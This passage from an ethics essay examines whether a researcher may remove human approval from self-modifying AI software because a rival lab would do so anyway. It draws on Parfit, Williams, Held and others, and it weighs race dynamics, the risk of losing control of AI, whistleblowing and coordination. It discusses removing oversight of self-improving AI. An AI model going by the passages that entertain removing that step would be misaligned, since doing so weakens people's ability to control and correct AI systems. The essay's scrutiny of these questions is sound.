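This is a justification if officials have looked at the work and decided to allow it. If they have never heard of it, Hannah is only saying that it isn't her job to worry, which is closer to an excuse.

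### Would a worse actor do it instead?

If Hannah refuses, her replacement will probably be a colleague, not a researcher in China, so she has to ask what difference she herself makes. Suppose her company has 500 researchers who all contribute equally. If she left and nobody replaced her, the company would lose about 18 hours of progress a year. If somebody did replace her, it would lose even less. Her ordinary work adds very little to the American lead and, for the same reason, very little to the danger, so she can't count the first effect and ignore the second.

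Whether an act is wrong doesn't depend only on how much difference it makes. The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagined two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if the act alone makes no difference. If an American and a Chinese laboratory both released systems that did the same harm, neither could escape blame by saying that the other would have caused it anyway.

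Hannah might still worry that her replacement would be less careful. Bernard Williams described a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons. He hates the idea, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more keenly. Williams objected that utilitarians, who judge acts by their results, find it too obvious that George should accept, and give no weight to the fact that he would be the one doing something he abhors. But even if George should accept, his purpose should be to work less keenly than the other candidate would. If Hannah stays because her replacement might be careless, and then removes the approval step, she does what she feared her replacement would do.

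Suppose Lin does the same job in Hangzhou and her manager has made the same request. Lin can repeat Hannah's argument with the countries exchanged, and she may fear American domination as sincerely as Hannah fears Chinese domination. If both act on the argument, both laboratories lose their approval step. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side then scores 1 when it could have scored 3. This can happen even if neither researcher is selfish, because the scores could measure how good each thinks the result is for the world.

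Parfit called principles that fail in this way "directly collectively self-defeating". If everyone successfully follows such a principle, the aims it gives each of them are worse achieved than if nobody had followed it. Self-interest is self-defeating in this way in a prisoner's dilemma, and Parfit pointed out that ordinary morality can be too. Suppose two parents can each either help their own child a little or help the other's child a lot. If both put their own child first, as many people think parents should, both children get less help.

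Parfit did not think this refuted the theory that it is rational to pursue one's own interests, since that theory is about what is rational for one person. But he thought a morality should work for everyone, so a moral theory that fails collectively needs revising. In such cases, he argued, people should do what would best achieve everyone's aims if they all did it, at least when enough others will do the same.

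How much this damages Hannah's argument depends on her aim. If her principle is that people should protect their own country from a worse one, she and Lin have different aims, and Parfit's objection applies directly. If both want what is best for the whole world, they have the same aim, and at least one of them is mistaken about which country's lead would be worse. Hannah may be right, but Lin is probably just as confident, and each has learned about the other's country largely from people in her own.

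The symmetry gives the two women a reason to look for an arrangement under which both could hold back. It doesn't show that Hannah should hold back alone, since Parfit's revision applies most clearly when enough other people will cooperate.

#### What if the two sides are not morally alike?

Two people can use the same argument without being equally justified. A police officer and a kidnapper could each say that whoever puts their gun down first will be at the other's mercy, and most people would want the officer to keep hers. Similarly, someone could cite American elections, courts and newspapers to argue that Hannah is right about whose lead would be worse, however sincere Lin may be.

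This reply could be correct, but it is not enough to show that an American lead would be better. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that if morality counts everyone's interests, the moral case for racing requires one side's victory to be much better for the world. A small advantage would not justify racing, because racing also raises the risk of catastrophes that could harm everyone.

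Suppose racing raises the chance of an American lead by 30 percentage points and the chance of losing control of AI by 5. Racing is then worthwhile, roughly, only if the harm of a Chinese lead, compared with an American one, is more than a sixth of the harm of losing control (0.05 ÷ 0.30). If racing raises the chance of losing control by only one point, the threshold falls to a thirtieth. Someone who expects a Chinese lead to bring a permanent worldwide dictatorship could think the harm is above both thresholds, but someone who mainly expects American companies to lose customers could not think it is above either if losing control might mean extinction.

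The strength of the reply also depends on how the rival responds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country's conduct influences whether its opponent races. If Lin's laboratory drops its approval step because it has heard that Hannah's did, Hannah has helped create the threat she was trying to guard against. Racing would then do less to secure an American lead than the 30 points suggest, and more to raise the danger.

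Someone can be sure that the two sides differ morally and still prefer that both hold back, as Dario Amodei apparently does. Being right about whose lead would be worse doesn't protect anyone from the result if both carry on.

Hannah's case concerns a much smaller matter, the removal of the approval step. If American companies are about four months ahead, keeping the step for a year would shorten her company's lead of roughly seventeen weeks by one week. This would hardly affect which country led, so even if a Chinese lead would be terrible, preventing one isn't a good reason to remove the step. The argument might justify working for an American AI company, but it doesn't justify everything the company asks her to do.

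### Can a field that cannot coordinate have a duty to?

Nobody can make a binding decision for all AI researchers, but nobody could for the biologists of 1974 either when they began, and Chinese scientific societies organised their boycott of NeurIPS in only days. People can overcome this kind of inability if they work at it, so Hannah's excuse depends on whether they have a duty to try.

The philosopher Virginia Held discussed unorganised groups in *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970). In one example, strangers in a subway car watch one passenger attack another, though together they could easily stop him. Held thought they could be responsible, as a group, for not stopping him, because it is obvious that they should. In another example, passers-by find a man under a collapsed building. Several plans might save him, but they can't agree on one, and he dies.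 Held thought that they may not be responsible for failing to carry out any particular plan, but may be responsible for failing to organise themselves to choose one.

AI researchers are more like the passers-by, because they disagree about what to do. The people Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether regulators should set red lines for AI. Some thought a precise limit would miss the real danger. One researcher at a leading company thought getting people to verify that they were complying would be "a nightmare". By Held's reasoning, even if researchers aren't to blame for failing to adopt a limit they can't agree on, they may still be to blame for not creating a way to decide.

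AI researchers also differ from the passers-by. There are hundreds of thousands of them, in many countries, and some of their governments might forbid them to join an international group, which makes organising harder. But they have had years to organise rather than minutes. They are also helping to create the danger, whereas the passers-by played no part in the building's collapse.

The philosopher Stephanie Collins argues in *Group Duties* (2019) that a group can have duties only if it has a procedure for making decisions, as a company or a state does. A research field has no such procedure, so it would be a mistake to blame it. But the members of an unorganised group can each have a duty to respond to the others in ways that help bring about the desired result, which sometimes means helping to form a group that can decide. On this view, Hannah is right that "the AI field" has no duty to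 hold back, but wrong to conclude that she has no duty herself.

Anne Schwenkenbecher, another philosopher, thinks that people can hold a duty jointly without forming an organised group. In *Getting Our Act Together* (2021) she links such duties to whether people can achieve something together and have reason to ask what "we" should do about it. But in a 2013 article she denied that all human beings together have a duty to limit climate change, because they cannot act jointly. All the world's AI researchers may also be too many and too scattered. The staff of a few leading laboratories are a better candidate, and more than a thousand of them, at American companies, have already signed the same letter.

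Hannah could start by promising not to remove human approval from software that changes itself, on condition that fifty researchers at each of five leading laboratories, two of them Chinese, promise the same. Until enough people signed, she would not have to give up anything.

That makes it easy to object that a duty to organise is too weak. Hannah could sign on Friday, feel she had done her part, and remove the approval step on Monday. If everyone only has to try, the whole field could do its duty without holding back at all. Others could object that the duty is too demanding. Poverty, climate change and many other problems also persist because people haven't organised to solve them, and nobody has time to help found a group for each.

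A duty could avoid both objections if its size depended on how much a person contributes to the danger, how much influence she has and how much she would have to give up to act. Hannah builds the software, so she has a stronger duty than a biologist who reads about it or an AI researcher who works on weather forecasts. Signing once would not be enough if she could easily do more. Nobody can say exactly how many hours she owes, but few people conclude that they owe nothing to charity just because the exact amount is unclear.

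#### Can opponents of a lever plead that none exists?

People who have worked to prevent any authority from gaining the power to restrain AI research can't fairly excuse themselves by saying that no such authority exists, just as a borrower who gives away his money so that he can't repay a debt is still to blame for not repaying it. A company that campaigns against every proposed rule, then tells the public that it would slow down if its rivals had to as well, has helped to create the situation that it says prevents it from slowing down.

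But someone can oppose one lever and support another, as when they reject a bill because it is badly written and support a better one. Five of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues clearly preferred measures such as compulsory reporting to fixed limits on what AI may do. They could still say honestly that the field lacks a good way to coordinate, since they had proposed one. Some interviewees thought that enforcing red lines would probably require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Someone who believes this has a reason to oppose such a lever, but their real position is that restraint would do too much harm, and they should defend that openly instead of saying that restraint is impossible.

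Employees also don't share all of their employer's guilt. If Hannah's company lobbied against safety laws, the company loses the excuse of a foreign rival, but Hannah loses it only if she helped, or perhaps if she had a good chance to object and kept quiet.

### Is restraint a matter for governments?

There is a good democratic argument for leaving the pace of AI development to governments. Nobody elected Hannah, and millions of people who might benefit from AI could fairly object if a few researchers decided to withhold it. This would be a strong reason against secretly sabotaging her company's software, but it is a much weaker one against refusing to write a piece of code, because her refusal doesn't stop the government from deciding anything.

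The argument also assumes that officials know enough to decide. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use, out of public sight. Officials can't regulate systems they don't know exist, so somebody has to tell them, often a person like Hannah. Governments and researchers are in much the same position as the clients and system builders that Orr and Davis describe. The clients had power but little technical knowledge, while the builders had the knowledge but felt they had little power.

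If researchers leave restraint to the government and the government leaves it to companies, each can hold another responsible and no one decides. Some of the students in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* were waiting for legislation, while the White House has accepted voluntary promises from companies to police themselves.

Hannah can do several things that don't require her to give up AI research or usurp anyone's authority.

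She can report the danger, and could start with her manager and the company's safety staff. This seems fairly easy at some companies. Researchers at leading laboratories told Field and colleagues that their employers encouraged them to discuss the risks of self-improving AI, though people who agree to such interviews may be unusually comfortable talking about those risks. If the company ignores her, she can go to officials. California's SB 53 protects some employees of large developers who report catastrophic risks. Reporting also respects the government's authority, because it gives officials the chance to act.

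She can refuse this particular task. Widder and Nafus describe an engineer whose team was asked for software to track the movements of garment workers. Videos showed the workers at work from six in the morning until nine at night, and the software would have treated their breaks as doing nothing. The team kept giving the project a low priority until the client withdrew. Orr and Davis recall that in 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on drone technology for the Pentagon, and Google gave the project up. The Pentagon continued with other contractors, so the refusal mostly changed who did the work, though it also made the project a public issue.

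She can support rules that would bind her rivals as well as her own company, for example by explaining to lawmakers how an approval requirement could work and what it would cost. This is the natural step if she believes that restraint is a job for governments. Someone who argues that it is, but opposes or ignores every attempt to legislate, is using the argument as an excuse.

Hannah can also keep in touch with researchers abroad. If she meets Lin at a conference, they could compare published methods for supervising software that changes itself, without revealing anything secret. Hannah might learn that Lin's colleagues have the same worries. This wouldn't prove what the Chinese laboratory will do, but Hannah currently believes it won't wait because a manager who wants the work finished told her so.

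These steps are much riskier for some researchers than for others. An American citizen with savings can refuse a task more easily than a colleague whose right to stay in the country depends on the job. Lin might face prosecution if she told foreigners about a danger in her laboratory. The less researchers stand to lose, the weaker their excuse for keeping quiet and the more they should do. None of these risks is a reason to think that the work itself is right.

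### If the rival really would carry on

Suppose Hannah learns from a reliable source that Lin's laboratory has already removed its approval step and won't put it back, whatever the Americans do. Her claim that a rival will carry on is then true. She has no hope of an agreement with that laboratory for now, and nobody could blame her for failing to reach one.

Even if a rival carries on, the harm may not happen. Suppose each laboratory that lets software change itself without approval has an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster. If only Lin's laboratory does it, the risk is 5%. If Hannah's does it too, the risk is 9.75%, so she would nearly double the danger by copying her rival. If the worry is that people will lose control of AI, taking the risk before a rival does offers no protection.

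Being ahead could help if the worry is what a foreign government would do with the technology. Hannah would then have to compare that harm with the extra risk, and a week's delay would still be too short to matter much. The choice would be much harder if the approval step delayed her company by six months, because Lin's laboratory could go from four months behind to two months ahead. Someone who thought a Chinese lead would be almost as bad as losing control might reasonably decide to remove the step. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, are uncertain whether a country should race if it is certain that its opponent will. They add that risks such as extinction may be much worse than letting the opponent win.

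Hannah might be justified in removing the step on these grounds, and if she had judged the evidence honestly but turned out to be wrong, she would deserve less blame. But the rival's conduct would justify only the risks it forced her to take. She would still be responsible for using any easier precautions that remained, such as running the software on computers with no connection to the outside world. She would have to tell her company and the authorities how dangerous she thought the software was, without exaggerating the Chinese threat to make her choice look better. She would also have to keep checking what Lin's laboratory was doing, because if it restored its approval step, she would no longer have a reason to do without her own.
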